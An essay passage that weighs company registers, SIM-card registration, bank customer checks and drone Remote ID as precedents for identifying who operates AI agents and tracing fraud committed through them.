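Company law deals best with things that change and multiply. A company can replace its whole staff, open 50 branches and still be the same defendant. Audits, directors' duties and court orders have also long helped to control organisations that look for ways round the rules. But a dishonest person can set up a company in somebody else's name. Company registers are therefore a good model for businesses that run agents openly, but they do little to help find an operator who wants to hide.

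Many countries require people to show identification when they buy a SIM card. The closest parallel is an agent that telephones people. Chan and colleagues suggest tagging an agent's internet calls with the identity of the person controlling it, to make scams easier to trace. But a fraudster can buy a SIM card that someone else registered, so the record leads to the wrong person. This problem would be worse for agents, because a fraudster can make only one call at a time with a SIM card but could make thousands with an agent account under someone else's name.

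The checks banks run on customers and their payments are the best match for hosted agents. A bank verifies a customer before opening an account, keeps payment records, watches for unusual payments and reports suspicions to the authorities. It doesn't need to register each payment, just as an AI provider wouldn't need to register each instance. Banks also deal with crime that crosses borders. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets common standards and puts pressure on countries that don't meet them, but there is no equivalent for agents yet.

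Bank customer checks cause problems that AI providers would also face. People without the right papers can't open accounts, and a false alarm can leave an honest customer unable to pay her rent. Criminals can also avoid the checks by using cash, much as someone could avoid an AI provider's checks by running an open-weight model at home. A model file is easier to move than a large, bulky amount of cash, since it can be sent across the world in an afternoon.

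Bank identity checks also keep customers' details inside the bank. If a hotel in Lisbon received odd messages from an agent, it couldn't tell which provider to complain to unless the messages carried an identifier it could read. Banking is little help as a precedent here, because a bank already knows which account a payment came from. Remote ID, by contrast, was built for a stranger who can see only the drone and wants to know whose it is.
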